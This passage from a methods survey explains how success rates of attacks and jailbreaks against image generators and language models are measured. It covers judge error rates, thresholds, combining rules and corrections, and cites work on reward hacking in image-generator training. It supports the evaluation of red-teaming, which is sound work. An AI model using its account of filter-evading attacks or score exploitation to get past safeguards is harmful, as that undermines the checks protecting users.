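Even so, the difference between 0.70 and 0.88 is large enough to matter, and the likely reason is that the two sets of images contain different types of mistake. In the object-swapping study, a failed image usually matches all of the target sentence except one noun. In the second study, the target texts describe whole scenes, and 49 images did not fit them at all.

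Suppose, as an invented example, that CLIP scores average 0.30 for matches and 0.26 for near misses, both with a standard deviation of 0.03. With 100 images of each kind, the matches will almost certainly have the higher average, so CLIP ranks the two groups correctly. But the scores of single images overlap, and even the best threshold, 0.28, misclassifies about 25% of the images. If the failed images are easier to recognise as failures and average 0.22, the best threshold misclassifies only about 9%.

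CLIP can therefore be useful for comparing the average results of two attacks but unreliable for judging the individual images counted in a success rate.

*Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on 953 paintings that 12 AI models had made from 73 prompts. CLIP picked the correct prompt for a painting from the whole list 87 to 90% of the time, depending on the version of CLIP. The prompts described very different subjects, so a painting's main subject was often enough to identify the right one.

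The second task was harder. Survey participants had seen several paintings made from the same prompt and rated each one good, neutral or bad for how well it followed the prompt. CLIP's scores had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.44 with the average ratings, depending on which of the nine versions was used, compared with about 0.7 between different people. This comparison favours CLIP, because an average of many ratings contains less random variation than one person's ratings and is easier to correlate with.

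Some of CLIP's mistakes were large. One prompt asked for two knights fighting on horseback, and people marked down a painting with only one knight, but CLIP still gave it a high score. Another painting was missing one of two requested figures, and its CLIP score didn't reflect this either. An evaluator of an attack meant to add a second person would need to detect when that person is missing.

Another cause of the disagreement is that the participants also considered style and visible defects, such as extra fingers, while CLIP embeddings contained almost no information about defects. When Asperti and colleagues combined the CLIP score with people's separate ratings of defects, the correlation rose to between 0.45 and 0.50. That is still well below 0.7, so defects explain only some of the gap.

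### Human ratings of similarity to a target image

For image targets, Shen, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, generated four images from each recovered prompt. Two labellers then rated how similar the generated images were to the originals for ten randomly chosen targets, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The table shows the results on DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts and generated images. Pixel similarity is 1 minus the mean squared error.

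| Method of recovering the prompt | CLIP image similarity | Pixel similarity | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1.65 |
| Captioning model, fine-tuned | 0.79 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.79 | 0.88 | 2.15 |
| PromptStealer | 0.82 | 0.89 | 3.95 |

Pixel similarity hardly changes between methods, although their average human ratings range from 1.65 to 3.95. CLIP similarity ranks the weakest method last and the strongest first, but two methods in between have the same CLIP similarity even though people rate one 1.1 points higher than the other.

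CLIP similarity and human ratings also disagreed on prompts sold in online marketplaces. The fine-tuned captioning model and PromptStealer both had a CLIP similarity of 0.83, but their human ratings were 3.35 and 4.05, respectively. On the main test set, the two measures gave opposite rankings, with CLIP Interrogator having the higher CLIP similarity (0.77 against 0.74) but the lower human rating (2.95 against 3.20).

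The human ratings cover only ten target images, while the similarity scores on DiffusionDB are averaged over 1,000, so some of the mismatch may come from the small sample. The finding about pixels is the most secure because it appears in all three collections.

Shen and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 for the two labellers. Alpha measures whether their scores rise and fall together. If one labeller always gave one point more than the other, alpha would still be 1. The reported value therefore supports the ranking of the methods better than it supports the exact ratings, and it wouldn't justify a threshold such as "a rating of 4 or more is a match".

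### A GPT-4o judge for writing inside images

The highest agreement on attack images comes from a narrower task. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks whose target is harmful writing inside an otherwise ordinary picture. GPT-4o first read the writing in each image, then decided whether it both answered the original request and was harmful. Three volunteers who had not helped design the method applied the same two criteria to a random subset of the images. Their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's on 92.5% of the subset, with a kappa of 0.85.

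Together, the two figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.5, so successes and failures were roughly equally common. Always giving the same answer would have been right only slightly more than half the time, so most of the 92.5% agreement comes from telling successes from failures.

Ying and colleagues don't give the size of the subset, so the precision of the estimate is unclear. If the subset had 40 images, the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 97%. With 400 images, the range would be roughly 90 to 95%.

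The kappa of 0.85 is higher than any of the three between volunteers in the object-swapping study, but this doesn't mean that GPT-4o judges images better than people do. Once GPT-4o has read the writing correctly, it only has to judge text, which language models handle well. Judging whether a generated cabin is the one in a photograph depends on visual details that may never appear in words. The kappa of 0.85 is also for a single verdict that combines relevance and harm, so it doesn't show how reliably GPT-4o judged whether the image matched its target.

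### Tests that score many measures on the same images

Each of these studies used its own images and its own question, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Saxon and colleagues built a shared test, T2IScoreScore, to allow such comparisons for images from ordinary prompts. It has 165 prompts, each with between 4 and 76 images, and about 2,800 images in total. People identified specific errors in each image, such as a missing object, a wrong attribute or a wrong position, rather than giving an opinion on a scale. A good measure should give lower scores to images with more errors.

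The images come from three sources. The researchers generated some from prompts with deliberate errors, such as one that omitted the teddy bear when the target was a Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear. Others are stock photographs. For the rest, the researchers generated many images from one prompt and recorded the errors the model happened to make.

The table shows the rank correlation between the scores and the number of errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. TIFA and Davidsonian split the prompt into questions, and the name after each method is the model that answered them. VIEScore has a vision-language model write a score.

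| Measure | All images | Deliberate errors | Errors the model happened to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.714 | 0.750 | 0.693 |
| TIFA, InstructBLIP | 0.765 | 0.802 | 0.716 |
| Davidsonian, InstructBLIP | 0.790 | 0.851 | 0.620 |
| Davidsonian, GPT-4V | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.730 |
| VIEScore | 0.378 | 0.425 | 0.332 |

The question-based measures lose most of their advantage when the errors are the model's own rather than deliberate. Davidsonian with InstructBLIP drops from 0.851 to 0.620, below CLIPScore. Saxon and colleagues conclude that the more complex measures they tested do not significantly outperform simple ones like CLIPScore, especially on these harder images. They did not test VQAScore.

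CLIPScore did even better in a second test, which measures how far apart the scores of two groups of images are when one group has an additional error. It reached 0.907, against 0.842 for Davidsonian with InstructBLIP. This result is weaker evidence for CLIPScore, because the statistic ignores which group scores higher. If each group contains one image and the scores are 0.30 and 0.31, the separation is perfect even when the worse image has the higher score. The statistic also counts a tie as no separation, and a measure based on a few yes-or-no questions produces many ties, while CLIP scores are almost never equal.

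T2IScoreScore also treats all errors alike. An attack meant to replace a backpack with a cabin fails if the cabin is missing, while a missing tree may not matter. A measure could therefore track the total number of errors closely and still miss the one that decides whether the attack succeeded.

Later comparisons show that agreement depends heavily on the kind of prompt. On long prompts, *TIT-Score* (2025) found that CLIPScore's choices between two images were not reliably better than chance. The paper's measure, which turns the image back into text and compares that text with the prompt, ranked image generators almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.929. Ranking generators is easier than judging single images because, as with CLIP's group averages, errors on individual images partly cancel out.

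Both CLIPScore and VQAScore do badly when a picture has to be factually right. In *GenExam* (2025), five experts scored 250 GPT-Image-1 images for exam-style tasks in various subjects. Scores from a judge based on GPT-5 correlated strongly with the experts' scores, but CLIPScore and VQAScore failed to capture whether the images were correct. *KnowVis* (2026) tested prompts that require knowledge of the world. Across three areas, the correlations with human labels ranged from −0.12 to 0.22 for CLIPScore and from 0.03 to 0.25 for VQAScore. A picture can contain every object in such a prompt and still be wrong, so VQAScore's good results on short descriptions of relations don't extend to these prompts.

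Evaluators sometimes compare two automatic judges instead of asking people. In *Blending Concepts* (2026), a test of visual metaphors, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 ranked the top five image generators identically. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on which of the two is used, but both could share the same mistakes. The researchers therefore also had five trained annotators assess 200 images using the judges' instructions. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which is calculated separately for each correct answer and then averaged, so a judge can't score well by always giving the most common answer.

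Stronger judges can also be much slower. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) reports that scoring 1,800 image-text pairs took about 5 minutes with CLIPScore, 10 minutes with VQAScore and 329 minutes with a GPT-5 judge.

### From ordinary prompts to attack outputs

Most evidence on agreement with people comes from ordinary prompts, and a measure might do worse on attack outputs because the errors are different. Ordinary failures tend to be missing objects or wrong attributes, while a failed attack often leaves the original subject in place, adds the target next to it or merges the two. In T2IScoreScore, agreement fell sharply from deliberate errors to the model's own errors, which shows that the kind of error can affect agreement even without an attack.

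The share of images that match the target also differs between plain requests and attacks. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of matches and 10% of failures. If half the images are matches, 90% of the images it accepts are matches. If only 10% are matches, it accepts 9 matches and 9 failures out of every 100 images, so half of the successes it reports are false. Its accuracy is 90% in both cases. A judge tested on plain requests, where most images match, can therefore greatly overstate the success of a weak attack.

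A judge may also agree with people for the wrong reasons. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) had people and multimodal language models rate the same pairs of images on seven attributes. It found that the models' verdicts can resemble people's even when the attributes are related differently in the two sets of ratings. A judge that relies partly on image quality, for instance, would mostly agree with people in an ordinary test where clear pictures usually match their prompts. That agreement would fall if an attack produced sharp pictures of the wrong object, because quality would no longer indicate a match.

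Results on ordinary images are still useful for ruling measures out. If CLIP fails to detect that a knight is missing from a painting made with an ordinary prompt, there is no reason to expect it to detect a missing cabin after an attack. A good result is weaker evidence that a measure will work on attacks, because it may depend on the kinds of failure in the test.

An evaluator can measure the judge's accuracy directly by having people label a random sample of the attack's own outputs, without telling them which attack produced each image or what the judge answered. With 200 images and an accuracy near 0.86, the margin of error is about five percentage points. When successes are rare, a random sample contains few of them, so the evaluator should also have people label more images that the judge accepted and report those results separately.

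## From scores to a success rate

An evaluation of an attack often reduces thousands of image scores to one percentage. The evaluator chooses a score threshold, the number of images per prompt, a rule for combining their results, and a denominator. Each choice can change the percentage even if the attack and the image generator stay the same.

### Setting the threshold

An evaluator can use human labels to choose the threshold. They split a labelled sample of the attack's images into two sets, then try many thresholds on the first set and pick one. They measure that threshold's error rates on the second set, because error rates from the first would look too low. All images from one prompt should go into the same set, since they often resemble each other. Neither set should contain images from the final test.

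Raising the threshold removes false matches but misses more real ones. The 200 images that four annotators rated for *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection* show how large this effect can be. If only "fully aligned" images count as matches, the annotators found 91 (45.5%).

| CLIP score needed for a match | False matches | Missed matches | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 65 of 109 | 4 of 91 | 76.0% |
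| 0.26 | 11 of 109 | 13 of 91 | 44.5% |

At a threshold of 0.26, the reported rate is almost right because the 11 false matches and 13 missed matches nearly cancel. They wouldn't cancel for a weaker attack. If only 10% of images really matched and the error rates stayed the same, the reported rate would be about 18%.

The best threshold also depends on what people count as a match. If "partially aligned" images count too, the human rate rises to 75.5%, and the threshold of 0.23 gives nearly the same rate. The same choice arises when judging text. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges of language models' responses to harmful requests, and counted partial successes as successes in the dataset that labeled them separately.

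An evaluator who wants to claim that an attack works should worry most about false matches. For example, they could choose the lowest threshold that lets at most 5% of non-matching images pass.

Copying a threshold from another paper is riskier. *PIXJAIL* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reimplements published attacks and their evaluations in software. Where an evaluation requires the image to fit the prompt, the minimum CLIP score is 0.26 for every attack. This uniform threshold may still misclassify more images from one attack than from another.

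### The number of prompts and seeds

Generating more images from the same prompt reduces the random error in a success rate, but only up to a point. Suppose an evaluator tests $n$ prompts with $m$ images each. Let $B$ be the variance of the success probability between prompts, and $W$ the average variance between images from one prompt. The standard error of the average success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{B + W/m}{n}}$$

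If the average success probability is 0.3 and its standard deviation between prompts is also 0.3, then $B$ is 0.09 and $W$ is 0.12. With 20 prompts and one image each, the standard error is 10.2 percentage points. Generating ten images per prompt reduces it to 7.1 points, and adding more images per prompt cannot bring it below 6.7. Generating the 200 images from 200 different prompts instead would reduce it to 3.2 points. Several images per prompt still help show whether a prompt works every time or only under some seeds.

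### Rules for combining images

Suppose each image has a 30% chance of matching and the evaluator generates five independent images per prompt. The average share of matching images is 30%. Under a majority rule, a prompt succeeds if at least three of its five images match, which has a probability of

$$10 \times 0.3^3 \times 0.7^2 + 5 \times 0.3^4 \times 0.7 + 0.3^5 \approx 0.163$$

If one match is enough, the prompt fails only when none of the five images matches the target, so the probability of success is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 0.832. The same attack can therefore have a success rate of 30%, 16.3% or 83.2%.

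| Chance of a match per image | Average | Majority of five | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 22.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 16.3% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 96.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 83.7% | 99.8% |

The gap between the rules depends on how evenly the successes are spread across prompts. If 30% of prompts always work and the others never do, all three rules give 30%. The figures in the table apply when every prompt has the same chance of success.

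All three rules are in use. Shahgir and colleagues require a majority of five images, as Maus and colleagues do for their first criterion. *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (2024) uses the average, which is the share of all generated images that a version of CLIP assigns to the target label. The prompt-adaptation experiment also took an average over ten images, but of similarities instead of successes.

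*Reason2Attack* (2025) generates four images per prompt and counts a success if any of them gets past the filter and is unsafe. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) uses the same rule because real users may generate several images from one prompt. This rule makes sense for measuring whether a persistent user can get the content at all. Averaging over the images better describes what a single attempt will produce, and a majority rule shows whether a prompt works reliably.

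The "at least one" rule also inflates the success rate when the judge makes false matches. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of non-matching images, the chance of at least one false match in ten images is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40.1%. An attack that never worked would therefore have a reported success rate of about 40%. If success required a majority of five images, the same judge would wrongly pass only about 0.1% of prompts, provided its mistakes are independent. If it makes the same mistake on every image from a prompt, a majority vote doesn't help.

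*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that differences in the combining rule distorted comparisons between attacks on language models. One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 responses per request, and a request counted as a success if any of them succeeded, while the older method had only one response. Even a 1% chance of success per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries.

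They also tested the effect of repetition alone by sending unaltered requests to a version of Llama 2 fifty times each, with a setting that made the responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best published attack on that model had a success rate of 88% under a similar rule, although with a different judge. An image evaluation needs the same control, so if an attack gets ten images per prompt, a plain request for the target should also get ten.

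### The denominator

Some attempts return no image because a safeguard blocks the prompt or the result. If an attacker makes 100 attempts and gets 40 images, 24 of which match the target, the success rate is 24% over all attempts but 60% over returned images. The 24% rate measures how often the attack produces a matching image, while the 60% rate measures how often a returned image matches. The rate over returned images can be high even if the system blocks nearly every attempt.

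*UPAM* (2024) scores an attempt that produces no image as 0, so the attempt stays in the denominator. *Reason2Attack* likewise divides by the total number of sensitive prompts. Sheng and colleagues divide by the number of valid prompts, so readers need to know what makes a prompt invalid. It is reasonable to exclude an attempt because the network connection failed, but excluding one because a filter blocked it removes a failure of the attack from the count.

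Missing images also complicate the combining rules. If a system blocks three of four images and the fourth matches, the prompt succeeds under an "at least one" rule. Under a majority rule, the prompt fails if blocked images count as misses and succeeds if the evaluator ignores them.

### Correcting for judge errors

The correction for a judge that says yes too often works for any judge with known error rates. It is easier to use when written with the false-positive rate $f_p$ (the share of non-matching images that the judge accepts) and the false-negative rate $f_n$ (the share of matching images that it rejects). With $t$ for the true rate and $m$ for the observed rate, as before,

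$$m = f_p + t\,(1 - f_p - f_n)$$

Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{m - f_p}{1 - f_p - f_n}$$

If the observed success rate is 20% and the false positive and false negative rates are both 8%, the true success rate is (0.20 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08 − 0.08), or about 14.3%.

The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models that judge text. They show that judge errors raise the observed rate when the true rate is below $f_p/(f_p+f_n)$ and lower it when the true rate is above that point. When the two error rates are equal, that point is 50%.

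The error rates come from a limited number of human labels, so they are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues combine this uncertainty with that of the observed rate:

$$\text{Var}(t) \approx \frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n} + (1-t)^2\,\dfrac{f_p(1-f_p)}{n_0} + t^2\,\dfrac{f_n(1-f_n)}{n_1}}{(1-f_p-f_n)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of images that people labelled as non-matching and matching. With 1,000 test images and 100 labelled images of each kind, the corrected rate in the example is 14.3%, with a 95% margin of about 6 points. Ignoring judge errors would give 20% with a margin of 2.5 points, an interval that doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

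Most of the uncertainty here comes from the false-positive rate, so labelling more non-matching images reduces it most. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for choosing the ratio, which here gives about four non-matching images for every matching one. Labelling 160 non-matching and 40 matching images, instead of 100 of each, reduces the margin from 6.2 to 5.4 points.

### When the correction fails

The correction is unstable for a poor judge, such as the one that accepted 80% of failed images. If a judge's two error rates add up to 100%, it accepts matching and non-matching images equally often, and no formula can recover the true success rate.

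An observed success rate near zero may mean that the attack never works or that the judge can't detect this kind of match. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies language models that check automated transaction agents, argues that only independent human labels can show which is true. It also warns against using error rates measured on one unit to correct a rate for another. For example, a false-positive rate of 5% per image can't be used to correct a success rate per prompt. If a prompt counts as a success when at least one of its ten images is judged a match, the false-positive rate per prompt is 40.1%.

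The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates on matches and on non-matches are the same for the labelled images as for the test images. The share of matches may differ between the two sets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states that it relies on this assumption. It used GPT-5.4 to find similar pairs among 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviewers of scientific papers, and estimated the error rates from 164 labelled pairs. None of the labelled pairs compared two human reviewers, so the paper describes the correction as plausible but untested for such pairs.

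For images, the assumption can easily fail. If one attack's failures show people in a forest and another's show a cabin next to the original backpack, a judge looking for a completed swap will probably accept more of the second attack's failures. The observed rates can be misleading even when the judge is equally accurate on both attacks. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the observed rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures for the first system, and 76% and 16% for the second.

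Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of using a judge's error rates measured on one system to correct its scores for another. He compared two language models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the formula's denominator for one judge was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. In one biology comparison, sharing the error rates made the better model look worse, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. In his simulations, the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one when the difference between systems was large enough. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for each system, along with the difference and its confidence interval.

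### Can an imperfect judge still rank systems?

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), published by a consortium that runs standard tests of AI systems, reports how often eight language models gave unsafe responses. The judge, a group of language models, was particularly error-prone, flagging 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and missing 16.4% of unsafe ones. The benchmark covers only text responses to single prompts, so these rates don't measure how well judges assess images, but the statistical problem is the same.

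The observed rate of unsafe responses under attack was 18.65%. Applying the correction gives

$$\frac{0.1865 - 0.379}{1 - 0.379 - 0.164} \approx -0.42$$

A rate of −42% is impossible, so these error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flagged 37.9% of the benchmark's safe responses would report a rate of at least 37.9% for any set of responses. The error rates come from 859 responses to 15 original prompts, while the benchmark used 264 prompts and a different set of models. The labelled responses may have been unusually hard to judge, with fewer plain refusals.

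Maple and colleagues caution against treating the absolute rates as precise, but say the judge was stable enough to compare systems. The formula partly supports this. If the error rates are the same for every system, the observed rate always rises with the true rate, so the ranking is correct apart from sampling error. But with the published error rates, a true difference of 10 points would shrink to 4.6, so detecting it would take more data.

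A correct ranking doesn't guarantee correct grades. The benchmark grades most systems by dividing their rate by that of a reference system, and a ratio of 3 or more counts as "Poor". Suppose the true rates are 5% for the reference and 15% for another system, a ratio of 3. With the published error rates, the observed rates would be 40.2% and 44.8%. Their ratio would be 1.1, which counts as "Good".

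If the judge's error rates differ between systems, even the ranking can be wrong. For example, if two systems have true rates of 10% and 20%, and the judge's false-positive rate is 37.9% for the second and six percentage points higher for the first, the observed rates are 47.9% for the first and 47.0% for the second, which reverses their order. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may vary between systems and attacks. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it, and they give as one possible explanation that the judge failed to understand disguised responses.

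Changing the judge has reversed a published ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study of one attack on two language models, Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Using the same judge for every system therefore isn't enough to justify a ranking. An imperfect judge can support one when the differences between systems are large and human labels show that its error rates are similar for each system.

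### What a paper has to report

Sheng and colleagues show how hard it can be to reproduce a success rate from a published description. They reran eleven attacks on image generators and report an average difference of 2.1 points from the original rates, but positive and negative differences cancel in that average. The average absolute difference is 3.8 points, with 1.4 for the seven attacks that have published code and 7.9 for the four that don't. Even these figures may be too low, because the software rebuilds an evaluation when its result is too far from the published rate and keeps the new version if it comes closer.

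The largest difference was for *Reason2Attack*, whose success rate fell from 90% in the original study to 73.9% in the reproduction. Sheng and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like seeds, sampler settings and judge thresholds. The rule for combining results may also have contributed, since the original study counted a prompt as a success if any of four images succeeded, while the reproduction lists only one attempt per prompt.

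Rates can differ between evaluations by much more than these reproduction errors. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the original studies reported 100% for the attack SneakyPrompt and 30% for another, DACA. The 100% was only the rate of getting past a filter. When Sheng and colleagues tested both attacks with the same data, filter and judge, the rate was 53.0% for SneakyPrompt and 94.5% for DACA.

For another researcher to reproduce a success rate, the paper has to give:

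- the targets, the prompts or a way for qualified researchers to obtain them, and the version and settings of the image generator
- the judge's version, its exact question or target text, and the threshold, with a description of the labelled images used to set it
- the number of images per prompt, their seeds, and the rule for combining them
- the number of attempts, returned images, judged images and matches, with the reason for every exclusion
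- the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates for each attack or system, and the number of human labels behind them
- the observed rate, any corrected rate, and a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the test images and the labels
- the success rate of a plain request with the same number of images.

A paper that reports a success rate should also publish a file with one row per attempted image, listing the prompt, the seed, whether the system returned an image, the score and the judge's decision. Chouldechova and colleagues found that problems with a success rate are often impossible to fix afterwards without such detailed records. With this file, anyone can recalculate the rate under a different threshold, combining rule or denominator without generating the images again.

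## When the attack is optimised against the measure

Correcting a success rate for judge errors works only if the judge errs as often on the test images as on the labelled ones. This assumption can fail when the attacker has used the judge's scores to choose the prompts. Many attacks work this way: a program generates images from a candidate prompt, scores them against the target, and uses the scores to decide which prompts to try next. The argument that such a search inflates the success rate has four steps:

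1. The search keeps the prompts with the highest scores.
2. Every score contains error, and the error differs between prompts.
3. The kept prompts therefore tend to have larger errors in their favour than the average prompt has.
4. If the same scores decide whether the attack succeeded, the reported success is too high.

### A worked example

Suppose each prompt's score $s$ is its true match $t$ plus an error $e$, where $t$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed. The numbers here are invented but on the scale of raw CLIP scores. The true match averages 0.20 and the error averages 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. The score's standard deviation is then $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.03^2}$, or about 0.042.

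The best of 1,000 candidates lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, which puts its score at about 0.34. The expected error of a prompt with score $s$ is

$$E[e \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(s-\bar s)$$

where $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the true match and the error, and $\bar s$ is the mean score. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so half of the excess of 0.14 is error. The true match of the best prompt is about 0.27.

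The search found a better prompt than average, but a threshold exaggerates its success. If the threshold for a match is 0.30, nearly every search of this size finds a prompt that scores above it, but that prompt's true match exceeds 0.30 in only about 8% of searches.

### When the argument applies

Some attacks search for prompts without using the model that later judges the images. Shahgir and colleagues compared up to 512 candidate prompts at each of 100 steps using only CLIP's text embeddings, and used InstructBLIP to judge the images afterwards. InstructBLIP still makes mistakes, but the search couldn't favour prompts that benefit from them. Maus and colleagues, by contrast, used ResNet18 both to choose among thousands of prompts and to decide which had succeeded, so their search could favour prompts that benefit from ResNet18's mistakes. The two studies set different tasks, so comparing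 their success rates wouldn't show how much this inflates the measured success rate.

An error that is the same for every prompt doesn't change which prompt the attack chooses either. If a judge adds 0.05 to every score, the same prompt still scores highest.

One could reply that the score is only slightly inflated when the search is small or the measure is accurate. The table shows how much of the best prompt's score in the worked example is error, for different search sizes and two error sizes.

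| Candidates | Error with standard deviation 0.03 | Error with standard deviation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.053 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.069 | 0.010 |
| 5,000 | 0.078 | 0.012 |

Cutting the measure's error to a third cuts the inflation by a factor of almost seven. Searching fewer candidates helps less, because ten candidates already produce nearly half as much inflation as 1,000.

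A yes-or-no judge needs to be more accurate when the search is larger, because false matches accumulate with the number of tries, as they do under the "at least one" rule. If a search tries 5,000 candidates and all of them are failures, a judge that wrongly accepts one failure in 1,000 has a 99% chance of accepting at least one.

Research on training image generators gives some support to the reply about small searches. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) trained a generator to raise one score and tracked a second score not used in training. Both rose at first, but the second later stalled or fell. The generator had begun adding people to scenes that didn't call for them and drifting towards an anime style. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem, reward hacking, as scoring well on an imperfect stand-in for the goal while performing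 poorly on the goal itself. Training can exploit a score more thoroughly than a search for prompts can, because training changes the generator.

### Selecting images by score

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, measured how much of the gain from selecting images by score remains when a different evaluator grades them. For each of 200 ordinary prompts, they generated roughly 100 images from different starting noise and kept the one with the best score. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which played no part in the selection, then graded the kept images from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including accuracy to the prompt.

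| Score used to choose the image | CLIPScore | Aesthetic score | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 5.79 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.69 | 6.38 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 0.82 | 5.68 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 0.74 | 5.81 | 87.09 |
| All three | 0.77 | 6.06 | 88.18 |

Choosing by CLIPScore raised CLIPScore by 0.11 and Gemini's grade by 1.86 points. Choosing by ImageReward raised CLIPScore by only 0.03 but Gemini's grade by 2.80 points. The gain in CLIPScore is therefore a poor guide to how much the images improved.

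Gemini's grade also covers visual quality, so this test doesn't measure matching alone. In a separate test of whether objects had the right colours, the score from a question-answering model was 0.769 without selection, 0.801 after selection by CLIP and 0.830 after selection by ImageReward. Part of the gain from selection by CLIP was therefore real, as in the worked example.

### Images that fool a classifier

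*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) presents SAGE, a program that looks for inputs on which image generators fail. It starts from a prompt such as "A photo of a cat" and changes the text or the starting noise until classifiers no longer detect the object. The generator may have stopped drawing a cat, or it may have drawn one that the classifiers don't recognise. The researchers found that classifier mistakes caused most of the apparent failures, so they looked for a measure that was harder to fool.

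SAGE combines four models: a Vision Transformer, the object detector Detectron2, a classifier that does well on corrupted photographs, and a classifier trained on images reduced to their outlines. It adds up the probabilities that the four models assign to the object. The outline classifier reduces reliance on texture, which can change completely when the style changes. In an experiment with 40 repetitions, people confirmed 32.5% of the failures found without the outline classifier and 77.5% of those found with it.

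The main experiment covered 20 kinds of object. Three people rated each image from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the prompt, and images with an average of at least 3 counted as correct. The table shows how often the searches found a failure of Stable Diffusion 2.1, as judged by the classifiers and by people.

| What the search changed | Method | Success by classifiers | Success by people |
|---|---|---|---|
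| Starting noise | Standard attack | 64.3% | 12.5% |
| Starting noise | SAGE | 100.0% | 80.7% |
| Text prompt | Simple word-by-word search | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| Text prompt | SAGE | 55.3% | 59.8% |

The standard attack on the starting noise loses about four fifths of its apparent successes when people judge the images, while SAGE loses about one fifth. Combining four classifiers reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the search could still exploit mistakes all four shared.

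For SAGE's text prompts, the attack success rate is higher when people judge the images than when classifiers do. The classifiers check only for the object, while people also reject an image if it shows the wrong action, number or viewpoint. Selection raises the automatic rate, but the classifiers lower it by missing some kinds of success. The last step of the argument therefore holds only if the measure has no larger error that lowers the rate.

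Liu and colleagues also ran searches with a target class. These produced distorted images that both a standard and a robust classifier confidently assigned to the target, although people could not recognise anything in them. One was a white texture with black spots, a pattern typical of Dalmatians.

Images that fool a classifier outright are a different problem from the selection effect. In the worked example, ordinary errors occur in both directions, and the search keeps prompts that are truly better than average as well as lucky. An image that fools the classifier may not show the target at all, so its true match can be zero. A labelled sample of ordinary images gives little warning of this, because it will rarely include such an image.

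The risk depends on what the attacker can change. The searches through the starting noise used gradients, which show how to adjust each number in the noise to change the classifiers' output. An attacker who can change only the words of the prompt has less control over fine texture, but can still exploit a weakness of the measure, for example by getting the generator to write the target's name in the image.

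### When the generator and the evaluator share a component

An evaluator can repeat the generator's mistakes even when the attack isn't optimised against it. The CLIP score and early versions of Stable Diffusion both use a CLIP text encoder. If the encoder gives two sentences nearly the same embedding, the generator may depict the wrong one, and the score may not reflect the error.

Liu and colleagues give an example of this problem in the generator. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which also uses a CLIP encoder, consistently treated "a cat drawing a flower" as a drawing of a cat and a flower. For prompts that depend on how a noun relates to a verb, people counted 90.4% of its images as failures, compared with 26.5% for DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5-XXL as its text encoder. For prompts that depend on which adjective belongs to which noun, the rates were 91.5% and 31.4%. The two generators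 differ in other ways, but Liu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to CLIP's training.

A CLIP-based evaluator is likely to be weak on these same relations, so it would err most often on the mistakes that this generator makes most often. Testing the evaluator on labelled images from a generator with a different encoder could therefore overstate its accuracy here.

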